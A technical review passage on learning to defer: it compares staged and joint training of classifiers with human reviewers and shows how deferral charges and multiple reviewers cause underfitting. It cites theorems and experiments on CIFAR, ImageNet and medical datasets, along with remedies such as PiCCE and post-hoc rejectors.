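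Charusaie and colleagues asked how much system accuracy staged training can lose compared with joint training. They measured capacity by *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. Write d(H) for the VC dimension of the classifier's class and d(R) for that of the rejector's. Their theorem is

1 / (d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R) / d(H)

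where Δ is the system error of staged training minus that of joint training. It is a worst case over all data and reviewers, for the most favorable pair of model classes with those dimensions. The theorem assumes two possible labels, and it assumes that both methods find the exact minimum of their error counts on the true distribution. Finite data and surrogate losses therefore play no part in it.

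The upper bound comes from an artificial pair of classes in which the classifier can answer "positive" on at most d(H) inputs and the rejector can defer on at most d(R). Deferring lets the classifier use as many as d(R) of its positive answers on other inputs. The least valuable d(R) of its d(H) positive answers contribute at most d(R)/d(H) of the accuracy, so joint training can gain no more than that. The bound shows that some classes of a given capacity have a small gap, but it doesn't guarantee a small gap for any particular neural network.

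The lower bound holds for every pair of classes, as long as the rejector's VC dimension is at least 2. For straight lines, the proof amounts to placing four kinds of case at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. No line classifies all four corners correctly, but for any three, some line does. Each corner has about a quarter of the cases, with one corner slightly more common and another slightly less common. Plain training misclassifies the least common corner. If the reviewer is also wrong there but right on the most common corner, the staged system has an error of about 25%, and no rejector can reduce it. Joint training defers the most common corner to the reviewer and fits the line to the other three, so the system makes no errors.

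In this example, each classifier is wrong on one of the four corners. Both have a standalone accuracy of about 75%, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, yet joint training raises system accuracy by 25 points. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the standalone gap.

A small gain in system accuracy can also come with a large loss in standalone accuracy. If the plain line classifies 75% of group R and 99% of group B correctly, fitting the line to B alone would raise system accuracy from 99.6% to 100% but lower standalone accuracy from 84.6% to 70%. A team comparing the two systems might dismiss the 0.4-point difference as noise, even though the classifier's standalone accuracy fell by nearly 15 points.

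### Experiments with larger models

Charusaie and colleagues tested the effect of capacity on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Like Mozannar and Sontag, who had used the same dataset, they simulated a reviewer who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. They trained small convolutional networks in eight sizes, from one filter in each convolutional layer to 100, with wider later layers as well, and kept the rejector's size fixed. Over ten repetitions, the advantage of joint training in system accuracy shrank as the number of classifier parameters grew, as the theorem had suggested. They kept the architecture simple because stronger networks come close to perfect accuracy on these images and would have hidden the trend.

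Joint training used the loss L_CE^α, with α tuned between 0 and 1 on validation data, so the classifier may have learned less about the cases the reviewer handles well.

An earlier simulation suggests that α matters most when capacity is very low. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random versions of their two-group problem, each with ten features and 1,000 training cases, and fitted linear models. With α = 0, joint training beat a staged baseline by 6.4 points of system accuracy on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). With α = 0.5 or 1, it only matched the baseline. In their view, the model was still being trained to fit every label and was too simple to do that and also adapt to the expert. Keeping α at 1 may therefore protect a very simple classifier's standalone accuracy but lose most of the benefit of joint training.

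Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, varied model capacity on two tasks with real human answers. One was sorting galaxies into five classes, and the other was finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 slides that pathologists had read under time pressure. The table shows how much joint training reduced loss compared with training the same kind of model first and the deferral rule afterwards. The loss includes a penalty for consulting the human, and the reductions are averaged over a range of penalties.

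| Classifier | Galaxies | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| Two layers, 20 hidden units | not reported | 1.8% |
| Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 0.03% |
| Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | not reported |

When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the gain for the 50-unit model on the slides went back up to 1.7%. Weighting errors unequally means that even a model that had seemed large enough must again trade one kind of error for the other. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a similar trend for models that learn which action to take from recorded rewards. Adding a human helped most when the model had only two hidden units, and helped less as capacity grew.

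Almost all of these comparisons measure the performance of the whole system. They support the view that larger models have less to gain from specializing, but a model may specialize anyway. Wilder and colleagues measured the classifier's own errors on the slides, using the 50-unit model, whose average gain was close to zero. Joint training cut the model's error rate from 29% to zero in a region that held 10% of the slides but over 68% of the pathologists' errors. The model made more errors than before in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The first region contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides. Still, this is the pattern one would expect from specialization, even though the model seemed to have almost nothing to gain from it.

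The galaxy results include a similar case. On one of the five classes, the jointly trained model had a higher error rate than the separately trained model when each worked alone, but a lower error rate when each worked with people.

Whether extra capacity also closes the standalone gap probably depends on the training objective. L_CE with α = 1 gives every label full weight, so a larger network should fit the deferred cases as well. Wilder and colleagues applied their loss to a blend of the human's and the model's predictions. Once the system is nearly certain to consult the human on a case, that loss provides little training signal on it, and adding parameters would not restore the signal.

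### Limited data

A shortage of data can have much the same effect as a shortage of parameters, since a classifier can't learn a complicated boundary from a few examples. Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a reviewer who knew five of the ten classes. L_CE reached a system accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the staged baseline. This is weak evidence of specialization, because they used α = 1. They attribute the advantage to training one network instead of the two the baseline needed.

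Joint training loses this advantage when the reviewer has answered only some of the cases. A hospital may have 50,000 labeled X-rays, of which its reviewer has read only 5,000. Staged training can fit the classifier to all 50,000 and the rejector to the 5,000, while ordinary joint training can use only the 5,000. Charusaie and colleagues derived error bounds for both methods, assuming that the model class contains the best possible classifier, so limited capacity is not a problem. The classifier's term in the staged bound shrinks as the number of cases the reviewer has not read grows, while in the joint bound it shrinks only as the number she has read grows. Because these bounds are upper limits on the error, they suggest that staged training has an advantage but do not prove it.

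Their experiment agreed with the bounds. When most of the images had no reviewer answer, staged training gave the more accurate system. Training the joint model on the labels first and adding deferral afterwards narrowed the difference, but this version was still less accurate than staged training when reviewer answers were scarce.

A classifier trained on only 5,000 of the 50,000 labeled X-rays will probably be weaker on both the cases it keeps and the cases it defers, which is underfitting rather than specialization. A plain classifier trained on the same 5,000 would be just as weak, so the gap in standalone accuracy between the two would look small. It is more useful to compare against a plain classifier trained on all 50,000, since the hospital could have built that one.

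Mozannar and Sontag also used images that had labels but no reviewer answers. They trained a separate model to predict where the reviewer would be wrong, filled in the missing reviewer information with its predictions, and then trained jointly on all the images. With reviewer answers for 5,000 images and labels alone for another 50,000, this method reached the 96.29% system accuracy quoted earlier, 1.2 points above the staged baseline.

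### Large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and some recent work on deferral avoids retraining large models. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* keeps the base model fixed because retraining can be prohibitively expensive. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proposes sending uncertain predictions from one language model to another without modifying either. A fixed model can't specialize, so adding a rejector doesn't change its standalone accuracy. Neither paper tests whether specialization decreases as models get larger. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) still calls joint training generally preferable where it is possible.

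When a team trains a large model jointly, the relevant capacity is that of the part it trains. Many teams freeze a pretrained network and fit only a final linear layer on its features. If those features already separate the labels on every kind of case, the layer has little need to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others. Otherwise, the team must still fit one straight boundary to several groups, however many parameters the frozen network has.

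## How deferral charges and multiple reviewers weaken the classifier on all cases

In the examples so far, classifiers often gained some accuracy on kept cases in exchange for the accuracy they lost on deferred ones. Two common features of real deployments, a charge for consulting the reviewer and the use of several reviewers, can make a classifier less accurate on both, which is underfitting rather than specialization. They affect even L_CE, the loss that otherwise looks safest for standalone accuracy.

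### How a charge smooths the labels

A radiologist's time costs money, so a hospital may want to defer an X-ray to her only if her reading is enough of an improvement on the classifier's. Developers usually express this by adding a fixed charge c0 to the loss for every deferral, so the loss is c0 if she is right and 1 + c0 if she is wrong. The best rule is then to defer only when her accuracy exceeds the probability of the most likely label by at least c0. If that label has a probability of 70% and c0 is 0.1, she must be right at least 80% of the time.

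The charge ought to affect only the rejector, since the most likely label is the same at any price. In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that it also changes what the classifier learns. With a charge, L_CE becomes

−log p_y − c0 · [log p_1 + … + log p_K] − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

To make deferral less attractive, the loss adds c0 to the weight of every label. Subtracting c0 from the weight on log p_defer would have the same effect on the comparison between keeping and deferring, but that weight would be negative whenever the reviewer is wrong, and the weights in a cross-entropy loss can't be negative. The drawback of adding c0 to every label is that each training example now counts partly as an example of every label. This is called *label smoothing*, and machine-learning researchers sometimes do it on purpose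 in small amounts.

Averaged over the possible labels, label i has a weight of η_i + c0, where η_i is its true probability. At the minimum, the label probabilities are proportional to these weights. Take an X-ray with three possible labels and c0 = 0.5:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Lead of label 1 over label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, η | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weight, η + c0 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
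| Weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The last row shows the network's output if the reviewer is always wrong on such X-rays, because p_defer is then zero. With a better reviewer, the network assigns some probability to deferral, but the ratios between the label probabilities stay the same.

The labels are still in the correct order, so the loss is consistent. With unlimited data and capacity, the charge would do no harm. In practice, training estimates the scores with some error, which can more easily reverse a smaller lead. The problem grows with the number of labels. If the same X-ray had 97 further labels, all of them impossible, each would still have a weight of 0.5. Together they would have 95% of the label probability, and label 1 would lead label 2 by only 0.006. Label 1 would be 2.2 times as probable as each impossible label, whereas ordinary training would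 push that ratio up without limit. A modest error in the scores could rank any of the 97 above label 1.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier was a ResNet-8, a small eight-layer image network, and the "reviewer" was a 32-layer network of the same type. They trained the classifier with charges from 0 to 1. As the charge rose, the classifier's accuracy fell significantly even on its training images, which is the usual sign of underfitting. Its predicted probabilities also spread more evenly over the labels, as the formula implies.

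They similarly found that when reviewers specialized in some of the classes, the whole system, including the reviewer, was significantly less accurate at large charges than a plain classifier alone. The same happened with the *one-vs-all* loss of Verma and Nalisnick, which replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and for deferral.

Mozannar and Sontag's original loss instead smooths the labels only on examples the reviewer got wrong, and reduces the weight on deferral to 1 − c0 on the others. This is an improvement, but the reviewer's mistakes tend to be on the kinds of cases the rejector leaves to the classifier, so the smoothing is heaviest where the system most needs a good classifier.

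### Adding the charge after training

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which train the label scores with no charge and bring it in afterwards. In the first, *threshold correction*, one network learns the label probabilities with ordinary cross-entropy and, through a separate output, the probability that the reviewer is wrong. The system then keeps a case when

1 − (highest label probability) < (reviewer's estimated error rate) + c0

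The charge appears only in this rule, so a hospital can raise it from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing the classifier.

The second remedy trains the network with L_CE at zero charge, freezes the label scores, and then trains only the deferral score. Each mistake by the classifier pushes that score up, while the charge and the reviewer's mistakes push it down. This is easier in one respect, because the rejector only has to learn whether the classifier or the reviewer is the better choice, not the exact error rate of each.

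On three image datasets, both methods gave higher system accuracy than the existing losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Threshold correction was slightly more accurate than the other method, but in a simulation with linear models it did worse than training the rejector separately, because a linear model couldn't estimate the label probabilities well.

These remedies stop the charge from lowering standalone accuracy, but as Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge, the system inherits any weakness of the first-stage classifier. That includes any accuracy the classifier may have lost through training with a reviewer at zero charge.

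### A one-stage loss without the smoothing

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, wanted a loss that could include the charge from the start. They first worked out how far Mozannar and Sontag's version shrinks the lead of the best label. If *a* is the reviewer's accuracy on X-rays like x, the lead is the true one divided by

1 + (1 − c0)·a + K·c0·(1 − a)

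With 100 labels and c0 = 0.5, a true lead of 0.30 shrinks to 0.026 where the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and to 0.006 where she is guessing. The size of the reduced lead depends on the number of labels unless the reviewer is perfect.

Their remedy follows from the deferral rule, which compares the reviewer with the most likely label and ignores the others. Only that label needs a bonus for the charge. Since nobody knows the most likely label in advance, the loss gives the bonus to whichever label currently has the highest score:

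−log p_y − c0 · 1{m ≠ y} · log p_top − (1 − c0) · 1{m = y} · log p_defer

Here p_top is the highest of the label probabilities. In the three-label example, with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the network's probabilities for the first two labels are 0.47 and 0.20. The first label leads by 0.27, compared with 0.18 under Mozannar and Sontag's version, and the 0.27 lead would be the same with 100 labels.

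The wrong label may be ahead early in training, and the bonus can then keep it ahead. If the reviewer is always wrong and label 2 is ahead, label 2's weight is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, against 0.60 for label 1. Liu and colleagues prove that the right label is ahead at the lowest possible loss, but gradient descent could in principle settle on the wrong one.

This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in their experiments. They used CIFAR-100 with a simulated reviewer who was 94% accurate on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. Their "system error" includes the charges for deferral, so it would rise with c0 even if the answers stayed the same. The table also gives the share of wrong answers, calculated by subtracting the charges from the system error.

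| Charge | Smoothed L_CE: system error | Smoothed L_CE: wrong answers | One-stage loss: system error | One-stage loss: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2% | 20.2% | 20.6% | 18.7% |
| 0.2 | 25.4% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 31.7% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 35.3% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 19.6% |

The share of wrong answers rose by 10 points with the smoothed loss and by one point with the new loss. The classifiers trained with these losses both kept about 80% to 88% of the images, so the difference comes mostly from the quality of the classifier. The one-vs-all loss did worse, with its system error rising from 24.7% to 50.7%. The same correction held that error to 25.2% at the highest charge.

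The benefit was smaller with ten classes than with 100, as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the corrected and uncorrected versions of L_CE had practically the same system error at charges of 0.1 and 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the classifier's own error over all test images. As the charge rose, this error hardly changed with the corrected losses, but with the other losses it climbed steeply on CIFAR-100 and more gently on CIFAR-10. The plots show that the correction removes the effect of the charge, but they don't measure the standalone gap because they only compare deferral losses with one another.

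Their theory bounds the classifier's extra error on the cases where the reviewer's accuracy is below some level. The bound gets looser as that level rises, so it is loosest on the cases normally deferred to her.

### Why more reviewers flatten the label probabilities

A hospital with several radiologists can have the same trouble without any charge. The usual extension of L_CE gives each of J reviewers a deferral score of her own and adds one term for every reviewer who was right:

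−log p_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log p_defer,j

Let acc_j be the accuracy of reviewer j on X-rays like x. Averaged over labels and answers, the label terms have weights η_1 to η_K, which sum to 1, and the deferral terms have weights acc_1 to acc_J. The minimum again sets each probability to its weight divided by the total, so

p_i = η_i / (1 + acc_1 + … + acc_J)

With a single reviewer this is the formula derived earlier for L_CE. With more, the denominator keeps growing, and the labels share an ever smaller part of the probability. For the same three-label X-ray and reviewers who are each 80% accurate:

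| Reviewers | Denominator | Label 1 | Label 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

In their 2026 paper on multiple experts, Liu and colleagues argue that this shrinking margin makes the right label harder to identify and so causes underfitting. Ten radiologists who always agree flatten the probabilities as much as ten with different strengths, even though the best possible system would do no better with those ten than with one of them. The 2024 correction doesn't help because it removes a smoothing term that isn't present here.

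### PiCCE

If the developers knew the best reviewer for each X-ray, they could train with her alone and keep the denominator below 2. Using the reviewer whose deferral score is currently highest instead can make the loss jump, which gradient descent can't handle well. Suppose that reviewer A read the X-ray correctly and reviewer B did not. While B's score is higher, the loss contains no deferral term. Once A's score exceeds B's, the term −log p_defer,A appears. If both probabilities are 0.2, the loss rises by 1.6 although the scores have barely changed.

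Liu and colleagues avoid the jump by looking at who was right first. They call their loss PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". On each training example it works as follows:

1. List the reviewers who gave the correct answer.
2. From that list, pick the one with the highest deferral score.
3. Add the label term −log p_y and the deferral term for that reviewer alone. If nobody was right, use only the label term.

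Suppose reviewers A and C read an X-ray correctly, B reads it incorrectly, and the deferral probabilities are 0.15 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. PiCCE excludes B and picks A, so the loss is −log p_y − log 0.15. The usual loss would also include −log 0.10 for C. If C's score later overtakes A's, the two probabilities are equal when they cross, so the loss doesn't jump. The same is true for any continuous base loss that is symmetric in the reviewers.

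The new denominator follows from ranking the reviewers by score. The first gets a deferral term whenever she is right, and each later reviewer gets one only when he is right and everyone ranked above him is wrong. So there is exactly one deferral term when at least one reviewer is right, and none otherwise. If V is the probability that at least one is right, the label probabilities are η_i / (1 + V). V can't exceed 1, so the denominator can't exceed 2 with any number of reviewers. In the example with ten reviewers, the margin is between 0.15 and 0.167 instead of 0.033.

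At the minimum, PiCCE always ranks the labels correctly. For its choice of reviewer to be correct too, there must be a single best reviewer, and adding her to any group of the others must do more than adding anyone else would to raise the chance that someone in the group is right. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild and show that it holds, for example, when one reviewer is at least as good as the others on every label and the reviewers make mistakes independently.

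Real reviewers can violate this condition. Suppose half of the X-rays of some kind show pneumonia. Radiologist B calls all of them pneumonia, C calls all of them harmless, and A is right 70% of the time whether or not pneumonia is present. It is best to send them to A. But one of B and C is always right, and a direct calculation shows that PiCCE's loss is lowest when B and C split the deferral probability and A gets none. Accuracy on these X-rays is then 50% instead of 70%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it doesn't always lead to a bad choice. When it does, only the routing is wrong, and the classifier's own ranking of the labels is unaffected.

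### What happened as the number of reviewers grew

Liu and colleagues ran the dog-breed experiment mentioned earlier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes 120 breeds. Each simulated reviewer was 88% accurate on five breeds of its own and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every added reviewer therefore brought some new expertise. The system errors, averaged over three runs, were:

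| Reviewers | Cross-entropy | PiCCE with cross-entropy | One-vs-all | PiCCE with one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% | 45.77% | 42.41% |
| 8 | 44.16% | 41.96% | 52.62% | 42.11% |
| 12 | 46.36% | 41.50% | 57.66% | 42.45% |
| 16 | 47.01% | 41.40% | 62.16% | 42.17% |
| 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% | 66.56% | 42.25% |

The classifier got worse even on the images it kept, so specialization alone can't explain its loss of accuracy. With four reviewers, the one-vs-all system kept 88.45% of images, and its error on those was at most 52% (45.77 divided by 88.45). With 20 reviewers, it kept 83.90%, and its error on those was at least 60%, even if the reviewers got every deferred image wrong.

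The classifier-only curves show the same pattern. Under the two older losses, the classifier's accuracy fell on all four datasets as reviewers were added, more sharply with one-vs-all, while it stayed roughly level under PiCCE. These curves also lack a plain classifier for comparison.

The effect is smaller with real annotators. MiceBone contains 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibers in three classes, and eight professional annotators labeled all of them. As the number of annotators in the system went from two to eight, the error under cross-entropy rose from 15.17% to 16.72%, while under PiCCE it fell from 15.23% to 13.35%. With eight annotators, the difference is about 52 of the 1,543 test images. Coverage under cross-entropy also fell from 61% to 44%, so the system deferred to its annotators more often even as it became less accurate.

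The other dataset, Chaoyang, has images of colon tissue in four classes. Only two of its reviewers are real pathologists, with accuracies of 87% and 91%, and the experiments with four to eight reviewers add simulated ones. The error under cross-entropy rose from 1.32% to 3.35%. With PiCCE it still rose, but less, from 1.22% to 2.04%. The lowest error with eight reviewers, 1.02%, came from PiCCE with one-vs-all, which kept only 20% of the images, so that error is weak evidence about the classifier.

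### Doubts about the explanation

The denominator may be only part of the cause of these losses. It divides every label's probability by the same number, so with any number of reviewers, label 1 in the example remains twice as probable as label 2, and their scores differ by log 2, or 0.69. A charge, however, lowers the ratio of the two probabilities from 2 to about 1.4.

The one-vs-all loss is even harder to explain this way. It has no shared softmax, and its label probabilities at the minimum equal η_i for any number of reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the losses that recover the true probabilities. Yet it had by far the largest errors in the dog experiment.

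Montreuil and colleagues derive the same denominator for cross-entropy but equally emphasize the individual training steps. When n reviewers are right about an example, its loss has n + 1 terms. If six of eight are right, the example carries seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Examples with that much agreement tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the difficult cases where the choice between classifier and reviewer matters most.

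The classifier may also weaken because the labels and reviewers share most of a network, which would affect one-vs-all as well. With ten reviewers at 80% accuracy, eight-ninths of the weight in the cross-entropy loss is on predicting which reviewers will be right. The shared layers may then learn features that suit this task better than classification. Neither paper tests this separately.

Montreuil and colleagues also criticize PiCCE because, when A and C are both right and A has the higher score, it raises A's score and lowers C's. A small lead at the start of training can therefore become permanent. In a simulation designed to expose this, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on cases that the specialist and the other reviewers all read correctly, while their own method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

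That method gives the classifier and the reviewers separate outputs. The label scores have a softmax to themselves, and each reviewer has a yes-or-no output for whether she will be right:

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j)]

Here t_j is 1 if reviewer j was right and 0 otherwise, u_j is the predicted probability that she is right, and λ sets the total weight on the reviewers. With one reviewer and λ = 1, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction. The gradient on each label score is the same as in plain training, but the reviewer outputs can still affect the classifier through any layers they share with it. Montreuil and colleagues recommend holding λ/J constant as the number of reviewers J changes, because with a fixed λ each reviewer's output gets less training as J grows.

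Their CIFAR-10 experiment includes a plain classifier, so it measures the standalone gap directly. The simulated reviewers were largely redundant because they tended to be right on the same images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on all test images.

| Training | 8 reviewers | 16 reviewers | 32 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Separate outputs | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
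| PiCCE | 88.8% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 83.1% | 77.2% | 68.0% |
| Loss with Ψ(t) = 1 − t | 10.5% | 11.1% | 10.5% |

With 16 reviewers, cross-entropy also reached 89.5% and one-vs-all 85.9%. PiCCE thus left a gap of 1.6 to 2.8 points, and with 16 reviewers it did no better than the loss it was meant to fix. The asymmetric softmax, an earlier design by Cao and colleagues, also has no such denominator at its minimum, but its gap grew to nearly 23 points. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to errors in predicting the reviewers' accuracy, which affect the label scores during training.

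The last row shows results for the Ψ(t) = 1 − t loss extended to several reviewers. This loss can leave the label order undetermined. The classifier trained with it did no better than guessing among ten classes, a standalone gap of about 80 points, while system accuracy was 70.3%.

PiCCE's system accuracy with 32 reviewers was 85.9%, about two points below the accuracy of its classifier alone. A team using that system could make it more accurate by switching deferral off.

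In another experiment, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only the final part, using real human annotators. With ten annotators, the classifier's accuracy was 88.8% under cross-entropy, 89.0% under PiCCE and 89.2% with separate outputs. Cross-entropy lowered the classifier's accuracy very little, even though the denominator could be as high as 11. This is some evidence that much of the harm comes through the shared layers. But one-vs-all averaged only 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over five draws of annotators, so some of its runs must have failed badly even with those layers frozen.

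Each of the two 2026 papers reports that its own new loss outperforms the rivals it was tested against. Both report that adding reviewers to the older losses can damage the classifier, but they differ on how far PiCCE repairs this damage. Independent tests on the same data would help to settle that.

### Is a single reviewer without a charge safe?

Narasimhan and colleagues say that L_CE and one-vs-all don't underfit when the deferral charge is zero, and Liu and colleagues say that underfitting with one reviewer arises only under specific conditions. The formulas support a weaker claim, because one reviewer already causes flattening. Setting J = 1 gives a denominator of 1 + acc_1, which is 1.8 for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. In the three-label example, adding the first reviewer reduces the margin by 0.133, as much as adding the next nine combined. If flattening alone caused underfitting,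 one reviewer should cause some.

With one reviewer, though, the flattening is limited because the denominator never exceeds 2, however many labels there are. There is also no smoothing term to raise the probability of impossible labels, and each example counts at most twice. Any underfitting from these sources should therefore be much milder than with a large charge or 20 reviewers, but it may not be zero.

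The experiments don't settle whether the loss in accuracy is zero in practice. Narasimhan and colleagues showed that the classifier gets worse as the charge rises above zero, but that result doesn't show how the classifier at zero charge compares with a plain one. The error tables of Liu and colleagues start at two or four reviewers, and the comparisons on real data by Montreuil and colleagues start at five or eight, so neither includes a single reviewer.

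The claim also applies only to L_CE with α = 1 and to one-vs-all. With a lower α or with L_RS, the classifier can give the wrong answer on deferred cases when there is one reviewer and no charge.

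## Training methods that keep the classifier accurate on deferred cases

A developer can avoid most of the problems described so far by leaving the reviewer out of the classifier's training. The classifier then has the standalone accuracy of a plain classifier, but it can't adapt to the reviewer. How much this lowers system accuracy depends on the model and the data. Developers who want some adaptation can include the reviewer in training and add a loss term that keeps the classifier learning from deferred cases, or they can keep a plain classifier as a backup.

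### Staged training

Mozannar and colleagues describe a simple form of staged training, which they credit to Raghu and colleagues (2019) and call CompareConfidence:

1. Fit the classifier with cross-entropy on every labeled case.
2. Using the cases that the reviewer has also answered, fit a second model to predict whether she will be right.
3. On each new case, compare the classifier's highest label probability with the second model's prediction, and defer if the prediction is higher.

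The third step treats the classifier's confidence as its chance of being right, but neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident on a kind of X-ray that it labels correctly only 80% of the time. The system will leave those X-rays to the classifier even if the radiologist would read 90% of them correctly. A common remedy is to divide all the label scores by a constant, chosen on held-out cases so that confidence matches accuracy. The same label still has the highest score, so standalone accuracy doesn't change.

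Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extended staged training to teams of fraud analysts. They reject joint training for real applications because it makes the system fragile when analysts are away. Their system has a classifier trained on all cases, a model of the analysts' expertise, and an assigner that distributes the cases.

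The expertise model takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each case. Most methods for several reviewers need every reviewer's answer on every case. The assigner distributes cases to minimize the expected cost of errors, within the number of cases each analyst can take. These limits are applied only at deployment, so a manager can set an absent analyst's capacity to zero without retraining.

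With nine simulated analysts, the system's misclassification cost was 8.4% lower on average than the baselines'. Some of that gain may come from the assigner, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of staged training alone.

A developer can also train both parts in one run and block the system loss from updating the classifier. The classifier learns from ordinary cross-entropy on every case, while the rejector learns from the system loss with the classifier's outputs held fixed. Leitão and colleagues credit this idea to Madras and colleagues and note that they gave no results for it. This method blocks more of the system loss's influence than the one described earlier, which still multiplies the classifier's loss by (1 − π). If the two parts share layers, the developer must also stop the rejector's loss from changing those layers, or the classifier will still adapt to the reviewer.

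Staged training also makes fairness harder to guarantee. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, point out that a fair classifier and a fair human can still form an unfair system. In an invented example, the classifier and the radiologist each miss 10% of pneumonias in men and 10% in women. They miss different cases in men, so a good rejector can avoid nearly all the errors, but they miss the same cases in women, so deferral can't help and the system still misses 10%.

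They also warn that once the classifier is fixed, there may be no rejector that satisfies a given fairness constraint. Their alternative first estimates the probability of each label and of the human being right, then derives the classifier and rejector together from those estimates. For inputs that the system always defers, their formula leaves the classifier's answer arbitrary, but a hospital that saved the estimated label probabilities could use the most probable label if its radiologist left.

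### Freezing an existing classifier

Many organizations already have a trained classifier and only want to add deferral. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, designed losses for this situation, partly because retraining a large language model could take weeks or months. Let g_top be the frozen classifier's highest label score, and let

q = exp(g_defer) / [exp(g_defer) + exp(g_top)]

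With one reviewer and no charge for deferring, the logarithmic version of their loss is

−1{h(x) = y} · log(1 − q) − 1{m = y} · log q

Training changes only g_defer. If only the classifier or only the expert is right, the loss pushes q towards the one that is right. If both are right, the loss pushes q towards one half. If both are wrong, the loss is zero, so the example does not train the rejector.

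If the reviewer is right with probability *a* on X-rays like *x* and the classifier with probability *b*, the loss is lowest at *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The system defers when *q* is at least 0.5, which happens when the reviewer is at least as accurate as the classifier. For example, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.7, *q* is 0.56 and the system defers.

This can fail if the developer fits the rejector on the classifier's training images. A large network may get all of those images right, so b appears to be 1 everywhere. Then q can't exceed one half, and the rejector learns to defer almost nothing. The developer should instead fit the rejector on labeled cases held out from the classifier's training, which means collecting reviewer answers for those cases.

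Mao and colleagues prove that the system's error approaches the lowest possible error as the errors of the two stages shrink. The simplest version of this result assumes that the model classes can achieve the lowest loss any function could. Specialization offers no advantage in that case, so the result doesn't show that a small model can be frozen without increasing the system's error.

Later work has mostly improved the rejector:

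- *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that the 2023 losses are realizable-consistent only when the cost of deferring is constant. It gives new ones that have the property when the cost depends on the reviewer's errors. With a frozen classifier, this property can't lower standalone accuracy.
- *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict a number instead of a label.
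- *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) also keeps every predictor fixed and trains only the router.
- *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* trains a score that compares how well the model and the expert suit each case. Moving the threshold on this score changes how many cases the system defers, with no retraining. Its accuracy was competitive with the baselines and held up better when the data were corrupted.

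A method described as "two-stage" or "post-hoc" may not use a plain classifier. Okati and colleagues fit the rejector after the classifier, but they train the classifier only on cases where its loss is lower than the human's. One of the two remedies by Narasimhan and colleagues freezes label scores that came from joint training. A developer who wants to protect standalone accuracy should check which cases and which loss were used to train the classifier before it was frozen.

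### Adding a cross-entropy term on every case

To keep the classifier learning from deferred cases, Mozannar and colleagues offered a version of L_RS with a second term:

L_RS^α = −α · log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_defer) − (1 − α) · log p̃_y

Here p̃_y is the true label's probability in a softmax over the labels alone, and α is between 0 and 1. The first term is L_RS without its factor of 2, and the second is the plain classifier's loss.

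The effect shows up on the X-ray used earlier to compare objectives. The radiologist has read it correctly, and the network gives 0.90 to deferring and 0.05 to each label, so p̃_y is 0.5. The gradient on the true label's score is

−α · [p_y / (p_y + p_defer) − p_y] − (1 − α) · (1 − p̃_y)

At α = 1 this is −(0.0526 − 0.05), or about −0.003. At α = 0.5 it is −0.0013 − 0.25, or about −0.25.

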